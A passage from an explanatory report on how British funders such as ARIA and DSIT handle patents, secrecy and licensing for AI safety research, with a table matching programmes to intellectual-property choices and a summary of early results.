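British residents whose patent applications contain military technology, or information that might endanger national security or the public, must also either get permission before applying abroad or file in Britain first and wait six weeks.

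Like the American Act, section 22 applies only to patent applications. ARIA's machine-learning organisation would have kept most of its inventions as trade secrets, so the comptroller would never have seen them. A British funder that wants to keep a technique secret therefore has to require secrecy in the contract, as ARIA originally planned.

### Choices and results

The table matches each part of the two programmes to the four choices a funder has.

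| Work | Choice | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's shared tools | Publish, or patent and promise not to sue | In development; the 2025 schedule had the main software finished by September 2027 |
| ARIA's machine-learning organisation | Keep secret at first, then let applicants propose terms | Cancelled before the main award |
| ARIA's cybersecurity projects | Publish specifications and proofs; owners decide about the software | Eight projects under way |
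| DSIT's Alignment Project grants | Recipient decides; government can pass on a licence | No known case of the government passing on a technique |

There is no evidence yet on whether any of these terms made AI safer. The open tools are unfinished, so nobody can measure how widely developers use them, and the secrecy plan was never tried.

The early results cover only the research. ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and is now testing AI tools with industrial partners. This suggests that some companies are interested in safeguarded AI, but it doesn't show whether different patent terms would have reduced their interest.

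The cybersecurity projects may provide better evidence. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams from a budget of £20 million, and is now backing eight projects with £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Anyone will be able to check whether the teams publish their proofs, and the attackers' reports should show how well the software resists attack. The deadline for putting the software to use will take longer to test, because ARIA can't reassign a team's rights until late 2028 if the projects finish in November 2027 as planned.
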